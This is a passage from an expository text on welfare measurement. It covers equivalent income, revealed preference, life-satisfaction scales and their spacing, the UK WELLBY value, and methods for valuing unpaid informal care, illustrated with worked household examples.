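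Suppose *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.005 per point on a 100-point health scale, and Omar's health is 60. His equivalent income is then 2,000 × exp(−0.4), or about 1,341. If the true *β* is 1, it is about 1,637, so underestimating *β* makes ill people look worse off than they are. Studies that correct for the two-way link between income and satisfaction usually find a considerably larger *β* than studies that don't. Errors in reported income can also make the uncorrected estimate too small.

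The data for this method cost little to collect, but it assumes that a person would give one life a higher score than another exactly when they prefer it, which nobody can test directly. It also gives Omar the average trade-off for people like him, which may not be his own. When Dolan and Metcalfe (2008) studied an urban regeneration project in Britain, the satisfaction method gave much larger values than asking people what they would pay. The results are more encouraging for income and leisure, where Akay and co-authors found that satisfaction scores and actual decisions about work ranked people's welfare in much the same order.

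Of the three methods, only direct questions can readily give a figure for each individual, which a measure based on people's own preferences requires. The satisfaction method seems more useful for comparing large groups.

### Ranking people without choosing a reference

An analyst can avoid choosing a reference level by ranking two people only when every reasonable level would give the same ranking. Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, tested how often this method can rank people. In January 2017 they surveyed 2,260 people in the United States online about their monthly consumption and their health (scored from 0 to 100).

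Each respondent then chose repeatedly between their own life and an imaginary one. Someone who consumed 800 a month might first compare their life with one of full health and 400 a month. The next offer was full health and 200 if they preferred the imaginary life, or 600 if they preferred their own. Four such questions narrowed the person's equivalent income to a range of 50. Further questions varied health and consumption in other ways, and respondents could always answer "I don't know".

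There are some lives that Ida prefers to her own, and others that she can't compare with her own. Decancq and Nys counted her as better off than Omar only if he would prefer all of these lives to his own. This test uses only rankings, so it doesn't matter who feels things more intensely. After dropping the 12 percent of respondents whose answers were inconsistent, they had almost two million pairs of people and could rank about a fifth of those pairs.

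When they considered only lives in full health, which is the equivalent-income comparison, they could rank 51 percent of pairs. They could not rank the other 49 percent because the survey gave only a range for each person's equivalent income, and the ranges overlapped. With exact answers, this comparison would rank everybody.

A much simpler rule, which Sen has defended, counts a person as better off if they have both more consumption and better health. It ranked 55 percent of pairs, far more than the strict test. This rule can disagree with equivalent income because people differ in how much they care about consumption and health. Suppose Lena has 2,100 a month and slightly milder back pain than Omar, but minds the pain so much that she would give up 900 to be rid of it. Her equivalent income is 1,200 and his is 1,500, so she counts as worse off despite having more money and better health.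 Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt equivalent income itself, no matter how good the data are.

The survey also casts doubt on a simplifying assumption in many studies, that people trade health for money at a constant rate. The choices of 95 percent of respondents did not fit this assumption. The sample was not representative of the country, but that seems unlikely to explain so many mismatches.

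### When choices are a poor guide

The main objection to revealed preference is that some choices are weak evidence of what is good for the person. People renew an expensive energy contract out of habit, take out a loan after misreading its terms, or accept the only job in town. To correct each mistake, an economist would have to know what the person really wants, which is what the economist was trying to infer from the choices.

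Even perfectly consistent choices may not show which outcome is better for a person. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes someone who can either share a prize equally with a partner or keep it all. He always shares, because keeping it would make him feel guilty. But he might be happier if somebody else imposed the unequal split, because he would have the money without the guilt. An adviser who had seen every choice he made between the two could not tell which outcome would be better for him.

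In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare in terms of people's choices instead of searching for hidden preferences. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule doesn't rank buying the jam against buying nothing, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available.

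For a consistent chooser, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference. For everyone else, it still never ranks options in a circle, so following it can't lead a planner through a series of "improvements" back to the starting point. It also never ranks an option above one the person chose from a menu containing both, and no other rule with this property ranks more pairs.

The drawback is that many pairs remain unranked, and amounts of money become ranges. Suppose Omar would give up 300 for full health after an interviewer mentions a small number, and 700 after a large one. His equivalent income is between 1,300 and 1,700. He is still worse off than Ida, on 2,000, but we can't rank him against a healthy person on 1,500. If a policy changes only how options are presented, we can never use the rule to tell whether it helped, although many people would most like an answer in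 those cases.

Analysts can rank more pairs of options by ignoring choices they consider unreliable, such as those a person made while confused, but they need a reason for each exclusion. If someone decides on Monday to save Friday's wages and then spends them on Friday, some economists would trust Monday's choice because the person was calmer, and others would trust Friday's because the money was then available to spend. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the choices alone can't show which one to trust.

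Their approach has more trouble with a mistake that someone makes every time. Suppose an insurance website always lists the best plan on its second page and Ida never looks past the first. She never chooses the best plan even though it is available, so the rule ranks the plan she buys above it. A model of what she notices could avoid this conclusion. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) discusses this conflict between the two approaches. But such models require assumptions about attention, and they too can leave pairs of options unranked. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that, in one model of limited attention, price changes can reveal what is better for a person, at least for choices between two options.

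None of these methods solves the problem of narrow options. A person who takes the only job in town shows that they prefer it to unemployment, but not how it compares with jobs the town doesn't have.

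## Reading well-being from survey answers

An interviewer can ask people how well their lives are going even when their choices don't show it, as when someone takes the only job in town. Economists have used such answers for more than fifty years, and the UK government now has a standard monetary value for a change in them.

### The main questions

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a manual from the UK finance ministry for officials who compare policies, lists four questions that the Office for National Statistics has asked in a large national survey since April 2011. People rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt.

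The ladder question, devised by the psychologist Hadley Cantril in the 1960s, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10. The top is the best possible life for them, the bottom is the worst, and they say which step they are on now. Each person sets their own end points, so someone who can imagine only modest improvements may put themselves near the top.

To measure momentary feelings, researchers ask people to rate how they feel at random times of day, or how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed summarising these ratings by the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling was a bad one. *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction* quotes their reason, which is that one person's 4 for a feeling may be another's 6. A researcher can identify someone's strongest feeling at a given moment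 by comparing only that person's own ratings.

Economists use life satisfaction most. It is also the only one of these measures for which HM Treasury recommends a money value.

### Evidence that the answers carry information

Asking people the same question twice tests whether they pick numbers more or less at random. Alan Krueger and David Schkade did this in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008), interviewing 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for feelings over a whole day. Few lives change much in two weeks, so perhaps two-fifths of the variation in life satisfaction answers is noise, such as the effect of the respondent's mood that day.

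This is a lot of noise for a decision about one person. Suppose answers in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points. With two-fifths of the variance due to noise, a single answer is typically off by about 1.3 points, and the gap between two people's answers by about 1.8. The respondents in households B and C answered 6 and 4, so their 2-point gap is about the size of a typical error. Averaging over thousands of people removes almost all of the noise.

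The answers also predict what people do later. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of people followed over time in three countries. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it afterwards. A single rating predicted leaving better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

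### What must hold for household C to be worst off

The answers were 7 in household A, 6 in B and 4 in C. C is the worst off only if the daughter's 4 reflects lower well-being than the parent's 6 and the gap is more than noise.

Each respondent's answer also has to represent the whole household. Nobody asked the daughter's disabled father, who may be more or less satisfied than she is, and one parent answered for all four people in B. Finally, life satisfaction has to be the right thing to measure. An office that cares mainly about material living standards could accept every answer as accurate and still help someone else first.

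This comparison of levels doesn't require equal steps on the scale, but the office would need them to compare averages or gains.

### The spacing of the scale

Suppose everyone in one group answers 5, while half of a second group answers 3 and the other half 8. The second group has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. But steps near the bottom of the scale may represent larger differences in well-being than steps near the top. One way to account for this is to take natural logarithms of the answers before averaging, which gives the first group the higher mean, 1.61 against 1.59.

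Suppose one person's happiness score falls from 5 to 3 while another's rises from 5 to 8. The average score rises, but the average of the logarithms falls, even though taking logarithms keeps the answers in the same order. A survey that records only the numbers can't show which spacing between answers is right. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019) that some change of spacing could reverse virtually any finding about average happiness. Comparing medians would avoid the problem, because changing the spacing doesn't change who is in the middle, but a utilitarian who wants the largest total needs the mean.

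One group has the higher mean under any spacing of the scores if its share of answers above every score is at least as large as the other group's, and larger above some. In the example, neither group meets this condition, because everyone in the first group answered above 4 but only half of the second did, while half of the second group answered above 5 and nobody in the first did. Which group has the higher mean therefore depends on the spacing. If the second group had been split between 5 and 8, it would have had the higher mean under any spacing.

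Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, because the chance of leaving a job or a partner fell by similar amounts with each step up. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the assumption that people's decisions to leave respond evenly to how they feel. If people put up with mild unhappiness and leave only when things get very bad, similar falls at each step would imply that the steps are unequal.

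### How often the spacing changes a result

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn a given result. They measure inequality between steps by

*C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation)*

*C* is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range of well-being. In the example of the two groups, the formula gives a tie when *C* is about 0.05. Each step between 3 and 5 must then be about 22 percent larger than the average step, and each step between 5 and 8 about 18 percent smaller. If the steps are any more unequal in the same direction, the first group comes out ahead.

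An April 2026 survey of 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States measured what spacing people have in mind between scores. Each person first answered a life satisfaction question, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the scores to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest an answer. Among those who passed the checks on attention and understanding, 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and the average *C* was 0.17 after corrections for careless answers.

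People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also tried methods that don't ask them directly. In one, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which shows how much actual height each step covers. This gave a *C* of 0.14, and the same exercise with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of up to about 0.2 as plausible, which makes the comparison of the two groups very fragile.

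They then re-ran the statistical analyses in 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. These papers contain 28,522 estimates of how well-being varies with something else. The last two rows of the table cover only the estimates that the papers' conclusions depend on. "Significant" means that chance alone would produce an estimate this large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Change in the result | Possible with plausible spacing | Possible with any spacing |
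|---|---|---|
| Estimate changes sign | 25% | 60% |
| Significant estimate stops being significant | 15% | 24% |
| Insignificant estimate becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The first row makes the research look more fragile than it is, because about four-fifths of the 28,522 estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. Plausible spacing could reverse the sign of almost none of the significant estimates that the papers discuss. But about 85 percent of results with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under plausible spacing.

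The 60 percent is also well below what Bond and Lang's argument would suggest, partly because Kaiser and Lepinteur changed only the distances between answers, while Bond and Lang also worried that people who give the same answer may differ in well-being. Kaiser and Lepinteur regard this second worry as minor, because when people answered on both a stepped and a continuous scale, the two sets of answers gave almost the same estimates.

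Measures of trust and attitudes to risk have the same weakness. Among estimates published in the top five economics journals, some spacing between the answer options could reverse 41 percent of those about well-being, 58 percent of those about trust and 56 percent of those about risk.

Comparisons of size are much less robust than comparisons of direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur used over 1.2 million American answers to the ladder question to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. If the ladder's steps are equally spaced, someone on $54,000 a year would need about $226,000 more. With *C* at 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000, so the spacing alone can change the estimate by more than $100,000. All these amounts look too high, perhaps because simple regressions tend to understate the effect of income.

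The same kind of ratio, *γ*/*β*, was used to calculate Omar's equivalent income from life satisfaction, and is used in estimates that put a price on unpaid care from carers' survey answers. The direction of such an effect may be reliable even when the estimated amount of money is not.

### When people use the scale differently

So far we have assumed that everyone spaces the points on the scale in the same way. But two people who are equally well off may give different answers because one avoids high numbers or stays near the middle.

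Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, which respondents rate on the same scale as their own lives. Suppose Ida and Omar both rate their own lives 7, but Ida rates the person in the vignette 6 and Omar rates the same person 8. If they understand the vignette the same way, Ida is better off than the imaginary person and Omar is worse off, so Ida is better off than Omar.

Angus Deaton objected that respondents may understand the same vignette differently. Some feel more sympathy than others for the person described, and people may fill the gaps in a short description from their own lives. Omar, who has a loving family, might imagine that a man described only as having a bad back has one too.

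In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 18 calibration questions, which are questions whose right answer should be the same for everybody. Nine were vignettes. The other nine had nothing to do with well-being and asked people to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on an invented map, using the same scale from 0 to 100 as the questions about their lives.

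Their main sample was 3,358 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and was not representative of the country. People who rated the shapes higher also tended to rate their own lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may better capture how people rate lives, or people may be projecting their own lives onto them, as Deaton feared.

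Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter is how many points higher or lower than average the person tends to answer, and the stretcher is how widely they spread their answers. With their estimate that answers spread out around a centre of about 60, the relationship is

*answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common-scale value − 60)*

where the common-scale value is the answer an average user of the scale would give in the same situation. The standard deviation is about 8 points for the shifter and 0.3 for the stretcher, whose average is 1. Differences of this size could change who is worst off among the three households. Suppose we multiply their answers by ten and give two of the respondents shifters and stretchers about one standard deviation from the average.

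| Household | Answer | Shifter | Stretcher | Common-scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 1.0 | 70 |
| B | 60 | +8 | 0.7 | 49 |
| C | 40 | −8 | 1.3 | 51 |

The parent in B now has the lowest value. These numbers were chosen to produce a reversal, but none is unusual on its own.

### What the correction changes

The welfare office can't simply give each applicant 18 calibration questions and correct their score. Benjamin and colleagues found that with so few questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy. Their methods instead correct figures for groups. To correct the gap between two groups, they

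1. estimate each person's shifter and stretcher from the calibration questions;
2. predict how that person would rate a life at the population's average level of satisfaction;
3. subtract the prediction from the person's actual answer, and compare the groups using what is left.

The table shows some of the gaps before and after the correction, in points out of 100, with other characteristics held constant. A higher anxiety score means less anxiety.

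| Characteristic | Life satisfaction: before | After | Freedom from anxiety: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Married | +9.7 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| College degree | +2.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| Religious attendance (per step up a six-level scale) | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The correction makes little difference to most gaps in life satisfaction between groups, but it matters more for anxiety, where it halves the apparent benefit of going to religious services. Average life satisfaction was about 67 and average anxiety about 54, and the groups differed more in how they used the scale near the anxiety average.

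The spread of well-being changes far more. Correcting for scale use and random error cut the variance of life satisfaction by more than half, and random error accounted for about four-fifths of the fall. The spread of raw answers would therefore badly overstate inequality in well-being.

The correction also passed a test against facts. People's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 should match their height in feet and inches. On a standardised measure where 1 is a perfect match, the correction raised the figure from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

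We can't run the same test on life satisfaction, because nobody has an independent measure of it. The correction assumes that how people rate shapes and short vignettes is a good guide to how they rate their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so a good part may be specific to life satisfaction and remain uncorrected. A statistical or language model trained to predict people's survey answers will predict their use of the scale along with their well-being.

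### Adaptation

After a serious misfortune, people's life satisfaction often falls and then partly recovers. Suppose the daughter in household C answers 7 before her father becomes disabled, 4 soon afterwards and 6 two years later, although her duties haven't changed. She may really feel better, because she has found friends among other carers and become good at the work. Or she may feel the same and use the numbers differently, because she now knows how bad things can get and saves the low scores for that.

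Calibration questions could help to separate these explanations if researchers asked them before and after the event, which Benjamin and colleagues leave for future work. They did ask the same people twice, typically seven weeks apart, and found that about 55 percent of the variation in the shifter persisted. Many people therefore change how high they tend to answer even over a short period, so subtracting each person's usual answer, as many studies do, would remove only part of the problem.

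Sen raised a different problem in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). He argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have and learn to enjoy small comforts. They may sincerely report high satisfaction and use the scale the same way everyone else does. Economists and philosophers call these lowered wants adaptive preferences. Sen later pointed to a similar pattern in reports of illness. People in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, who had much worse health care and died younger, reported the least.

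No calibration question can correct for this. If the daughter has given up hope of a career and is now content without one, she will rate the circles as she did before but rate her life higher. Whether she is better off depends on the account of well-being. A hedonist would say she is, if she really feels better. On an objective list theory, she may have lost something valuable whether or not she misses it. Someone who defers to people's preferences would have to decide whether preferences the daughter formed because she had no alternative deserve the same weight as other preferences.

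Sen's argument is a strong reason not to allocate help by life satisfaction alone. If two carers had the same duties and income, the one who had given up hope would report higher satisfaction and so get lower priority for help. But dismissing every high score from someone in hard circumstances would also be a mistake. Many people change their goals after careful thought, and an official who assumes that a disabled person can't really be satisfied is replacing that person's judgment with a stereotype.

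People don't adapt to everything. In the evidence HM Treasury reviewed, unemployed people in Britain report life satisfaction about half a point lower than people in work, even after accounting for lost income, and their scores stay lower for as long as they are out of work.

### The WELLBY

Officials need a common unit to compare a policy's effect on life satisfaction with its cost. The UK government uses the WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 a year per participant.

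The guidance derives the low figure from the value the government already puts on a year of life in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report life satisfaction of about 8 on average, and the guidance assumes that a life at 1 is about as good as being dead. A year in full health is therefore worth 7 points, and £70,158 divided by 7 is about £10,000.

There is little evidence for putting this point at 1. One small British study put it at about 2, which would raise the value of a WELLBY to about £11,700. The Happier Lives Institute calls this problem neutrality and lists it as one of three challenges for such data, along with the spacing of the scale and differences in how people use it.

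The guidance derives the high figure from the effect of income on life satisfaction. It uses an estimate that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. For small changes, one point of satisfaction is therefore worth a person's income divided by 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673, this is £15,649, which the guidance rounds to £16,000. The central value of £13,000 is the midpoint of the low and high figures.

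If officials used each person's own income in this calculation, a point of satisfaction would be worth about £7,700 for someone on £15,000 and £30,600 for someone on £60,000. A single value for everybody avoids counting the satisfaction of the rich more heavily.

The method assumes that all steps on the scale are equal and that a point means the same for everyone, and the guidance states both assumptions. Suppose that, for a year, a respite service would raise the daughter in household C from 4 to 5 and a social club would raise the retired woman in household A from 7 to 8. Each gain counts as one WELLBY, or £13,000. With the logarithmic spacing from the earlier example, the daughter's gain would be about two-thirds larger than the retired woman's.

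Values based on life satisfaction data can be larger than what people say they would pay, as in Dolan and Metcalfe's urban regeneration study. HM Treasury describes a study of homes flooded by sewage, done for the water company Anglian Water. Using the WELLBY put the harm at £145,220 per property, while a survey of what customers would pay gave £101,500. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about reducing the risk of a flood, whereas the life satisfaction data came from people who had been through one.

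The February 2026 version of *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's main guidance on comparing policies, defines the WELLBY but refers officials to separate well-being guidance for its value. That June, an MP asked the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the separate guidance (*Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament). She referred to the 2021 version and did not commit to replacing it. Officials using the 2021 version start from £13,000 and adjust it for inflation and for growth in national income per person since 2019.

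## Valuing unpaid care from carers' answers and choices

The daughter in household C looks after her father without pay, so none of her work appears in the household's monthly spending of 1,500. Economists call such help informal care. It has no market price, so they have to work out its value from what carers do or say.

### Four prices for an hour of care

Economists mainly use four methods:

- The replacement wage is what it would cost to hire a professional for the hour.
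- The lost wage is what the carer could have earned in that hour, or the value of whatever else they would have done with it.
- Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a carer says they would give one more hour of care.
- Well-being valuation finds the amount of money that would make up for the effect of care on the carer's life satisfaction.

In *The economic value of time of informal care and its determinants* (2019), Oliva-Moreno, Peña-Longobardo and colleagues valued the time of about 600 carers in two Spanish provinces in 2013. They used every method on the list except well-being valuation, and also asked carers what they would pay for a professional to take over some of the care.

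| Method | One hour | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement wage | €15.90 | €1,590 |
| Lost wage | €5.40 | €540 |
| Willingness to accept | €5.83 | €583 |
| Willingness to pay | €2.84 | €284 |

Suppose C's spending is in euros and the daughter gives 100 hours of care a month. Her care is worth more than everything the household consumes if it is valued at the replacement wage, but less than a fifth as much if it is valued by willingness to pay.

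The methods measure different things. The replacement wage, here the price of public home help, is roughly what the state would have to pay if families stopped providing care. It doesn't measure what the daughter gives up to provide it. The lost wage comes closer to that, but it is hard to apply to someone who is retired or has never had a job. Oliva-Moreno and colleagues valued time taken from paid work at average local wages and all other time at €5.05, the minimum wage for domestic staff. Their result of €5.40 therefore mostly reflects the domestic-staff minimum wage.

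To measure willingness to accept, interviewers asked carers to imagine that the state would pay them for one more hour of care a day, and showed them cards with amounts from €0 to €15. The researchers then used the answers to value every hour of care. These carers already averaged 97 hours a week, even after the researchers capped the total at 16 hours a day. One more hour may burden such a person much more than the first ten did.

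Willingness to pay depends on what the carer can afford, so a low answer may only show that the carer is poor. *The Hidden Value of Adult Informal Care in Europe* (Costa-Font and Vilaplana-Prieto, 2024) reports that the usual advice is to ask people how much they would accept for a loss and how much they would pay for a gain. On that advice, an official planning a respite service, which is a gain to carers, should use willingness to pay, even though it gives the lowest value in the table.

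Some carers object to putting a price on care. The Spanish survey listed feeling bad about accepting money as one reason for refusing it. In a French study, *Economic valuation of informal care provided to people after a myocardial infarction*, carers would pay €10.70 on average for an hour's relief, but eight answered zero, and three of those said that caring was their duty or that they wanted to do it. Researchers call such answers protest zeros, and both teams tried replacing them with the average answer of similar carers. This assumes that carers who object to pricing care value their time the same way as those who don't, and there is no obvious reason to believe that.

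Well-being valuation avoids these refusals because nobody has to name a price. Van den Berg and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2007), in *Monetary valuation of informal care*, compared it with direct questions in a sample of 865 Dutch carers. An extra hour of care was valued at €9 or €10 by well-being valuation and €10.52 by direct questions. This agreement is encouraging, but later studies using the method have produced some very strange numbers.

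### From life satisfaction to money

Well-being valuation uses the life satisfaction equation that gave Omar's equivalent income, with care in place of health:

*satisfaction = a + β* ln(*income*) *− δ × care*

where *care* is 1 for a carer and 0 for anyone else. The compensating surplus, *S*, is the income a carer could give up, if freed of the burden, and be no worse off than with it.

1. A carer with income *y* has satisfaction *a* + *β* ln(*y*) − *δ*.
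2. Without the care, and with *S* less income, the same person has satisfaction *a* + *β* ln(*y* − *S*).
3. Setting the two equal gives ln((*y* − *S*)/*y*) = −*δ*/*β*, so *S* = *y*(1 − exp(−*δ*/*β*)).

An analyst can also calculate how much extra income, *P*, would compensate a person who continues caring. Setting *β* ln(*y* + *P*) − *δ* equal to *β* ln(*y*) gives *P* = *y*(exp(*δ*/*β*) − 1).

Suppose a carer has an income of £25,000 and care lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points.

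| *β* | Compensating surplus | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | £9,800 | £16,200 |
| 0.2 | £15,800 | £43,000 |
| 0.1 | £21,600 | £160,000 |
| 0.05 | £24,500 | £1,340,000 |

The harm from care is the same in every row, and only the estimated effect of income changes. When that effect is small, it takes a very large amount of money to offset the harm. The surplus can't exceed the carer's income, because the carer can't give up more than they have, but the payment has no upper limit.

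### The trouble with the income coefficient

Published estimates vary about as much as the table suggests. Van den Berg, Fiebig and Hall (2014), in *Well-being losses due to care-giving*, used a survey of 23,285 Australians and valued an hour of care at A$115.20. Mentzakis, McNamee and colleagues (2012), in *Valuing informal care experience*, found that British carers providing up to 20 hours of care a week would need an extra £2,000 to £9,000 a week, depending on the measure of well-being. For someone providing the full 20 hours, this is £100 to £450 an hour. The differences between the measures were not statistically significant, so even a gap this large could be due to chance.

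The Dutch study surveyed each carer once, while the British and Australian studies followed the same people for years. This probably explains much of the gap between €10 and A$115. In a single survey, people with higher incomes may be more satisfied for other reasons, such as good health or a cheerful temperament, which makes *β* too large. Following the same person over time removes the effect of temperament, but leaves only changes in that person's income. Many of these changes are temporary or are survey errors, so *β* comes out too small and the estimated value of care comes out very high.

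McDonald and Powdthavee (2024), in *The Shadow Prices of Voluntary Caregiving*, tried to improve the estimate with a British survey of the same people every year. They averaged each person's household income over all available years, because a lasting difference in income should matter more than one good year. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, *β* was 0.096 for this long-run income and 0.035 for current income.

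They estimated the long-run figure by removing the effects of care, current income and other changing circumstances, then checking whether people with higher average incomes were still more satisfied. This last step compares different people, so temperament can still distort the result. They also studied lottery winners, because temperament doesn't affect who wins. The coefficient on average winnings was 0.05, between the other two. However, the sample had too few carers to estimate the effect of care.

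In the published version of their paper, Costa‐Font and Vilaplana‐Prieto (2025) used the incomes of a person's partner and other household members to predict the person's own income. This corrects *β* only if a partner's income has no other effect on the person's satisfaction. That assumption is hard to believe because couples usually share at least some of their money, although a partner's income had no significant direct effect on satisfaction in their data.

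### Care after an accident

The effect of care, *δ*, is also hard to estimate. An elderly parent's health often declines over several years, and a daughter who sees this coming may become less satisfied before she starts caring. Comparing her answers before and after she starts would understate the harm. McDonald and Powdthavee therefore looked separately at people caring for a household member who had an accident in the past year, since few people foresee an accident.

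Caring after an accident lowered satisfaction by 0.192 points, compared with 0.087 for other care. The study separately estimated that having a household member in an accident lowered satisfaction by 0.046 points, whether or not the person gave care. In *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families*, a review of 141 studies, Dang, Tabinga and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between "caring for" someone and "caring about" them. If a nurse took over all the work in household C, the daughter would still worry about her father. An analyst who attributed her worry to the work would overstate how much the nurse could help her.

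The sample's average income, adjusted for household size, was £15,228 a year. The surpluses in the first two rows below come from McDonald and Powdthavee. The other amounts come from applying the two formulas to their estimate of *δ*. The last row uses the effect of income behind the UK government's high value for a WELLBY, converted to a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of *β* | *β* | Compensating surplus | Payment required |
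|---|---|---|---|
| Current income | 0.035 | £15,165 | £3.7 million |
| Long-run income | 0.096 | £13,167 | £97,000 |
| UK government guidance | 1.18 | £2,300 | £2,700 |

McDonald and Powdthavee prefer the figure of £13,167 for the first year of care. For comparison, they calculate that 20 hours of paid care a week would cost £9,360 a year. An earlier version of their study reported the payment instead, and IZA, a labour economics institute, summarised the result as more than £100,000 a year. The later figure looks far more reasonable mainly because the surplus can't exceed income, and it is still 86 percent of the average income in the sample.

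The upper limit also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. McDonald and Powdthavee's margins of error allow for uncertainty about *δ* but not about *β*. Given the standard error they report, the long-run *β* could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.14. Over that range, the surplus would be between £11,300 and £14,900, and the payment between £43,000 and £750,000.

For the same reason, surpluses for separate losses can't simply be added together. McDonald and Powdthavee add £13,167 for the care to £5,797 for the distress of the accident and get £18,964, which is more than the average person's income. Entering both losses into the formula at once gives about £13,950.

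Surpluses also convert poorly into hourly rates. The surplus was £12,372 for people caring for up to 20 hours a week and £14,730 for those caring for 100 hours or more, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing by the hours gives at least £11.90 an hour for the first group and at most £2.80 for the second, so an hour of care would appear to be worth much less when the carer works longer hours.

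The accident design is sensible, but it may not isolate unexpected care. Someone who had looked after a frail husband for years would count as an accident carer if he fell and needed a doctor. Satisfaction also did not clearly fall before either kind of care began, so anticipation may not explain why accident care looks worse. Perhaps families find it harder to arrange help at short notice. Only 595 of the survey's 129,524 observations involved care after an accident, too few to settle the question.

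### What the other European studies add

Costa‐Font and Vilaplana‐Prieto studied people in ten European countries. Providing care lowered carers' life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or by 0.42 points when they lived with the person they cared for. They put the average surplus at €13,101 a year, or €9.55 an hour, and at €36,693 a year for live-in carers. At the government's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, a loss of 0.42 points for a year comes to about £5,500.

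The average of €9.55 is close to the Dutch result, but the annual and hourly figures for individual countries are hard to reconcile. Spain has the largest annual surplus, €28,196, and the smallest hourly one, about €5. Spanish carers reported 4.9 hours of care a day, so the annual figure would imply nearly €16 an hour. Officials should be wary of using the hourly figure for any one country.

The evidence that providing care makes carers worse off is much stronger than the evidence on what their care is worth in money. *The Well-Being Costs of Informal Caregiving* followed 28,663 carers in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia. Their well-being fell after they started caring, and it fell further when they spent more time on care. Women's losses were larger and lasted longer than men's.

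*The Impact of Informal Caregiving on the Well-being of Older Adults*, published in 2026 by the Canadian research centre CIRANO, used surveys conducted in 27 European countries between 2004 and 2022. It covered people who regularly gave personal care to someone in their own household. Caring raised depressive symptoms by about 25 percent and lowered quality of life by about 6 percent. The effects were largest for people caring for a spouse, and they continued after the care ended.

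If that is right, valuing only the years of care leaves out part of the harm. There is reason for some caution about the result, because the CIRANO study used earlier caring to predict present caring. This method works only if earlier caring has no lasting effect of its own beyond what the model allows for, and the study's finding that the effects last makes that assumption harder to defend.

Caring may have a lasting effect on friendships. Fawaz, Mira and Chen (2026), in *The Burden of Informal Care*, found that intensive caring made European women aged 50 to 70 less satisfied with their close relationships but did not reduce how many they had.

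All these estimates are net of what the carer gains. *Exploring the experience of informal caregivers of dependent elderly people*, a Chinese study, valued the good and bad sides of caring separately for a carer with an average income of about 4,860 yuan a month. A rise from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale of how much caring disrupted the carer's schedule was equivalent to losing 1,166 yuan a month. The same rise in self-esteem from caring was equivalent to gaining 1,745 yuan. A carer who finds the work very satisfying may therefore have a surplus near zero. The care still has value, because the father needs it and the state would have to pay someone to replace it.

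### What giving care reveals

Economists can also try to infer a family's preferences from the hours of care its members provide. They build a model of how family members make decisions, usually called a structural model, and look for the preferences that would best explain what the family does. One of these is how much the carer values the recipient's well-being.

In a simple version, the daughter keeps adding hours until one more would cost her more than it is worth to her. Let *c* be the cost to her of the last hour, *b* the benefit to her father, and *m* any other reason she has for giving it, such as a sense of duty. If *λ* is the weight she puts on her father's well-being, then at the point where she stops

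*c = λb + m*, so *λ = (c − m)/b*

An economist who sees only the hours has to assume values for everything except *λ*. The daughter chooses the same hours under all the invented numbers below.

| Her situation | *c* | *b* | *m* | *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
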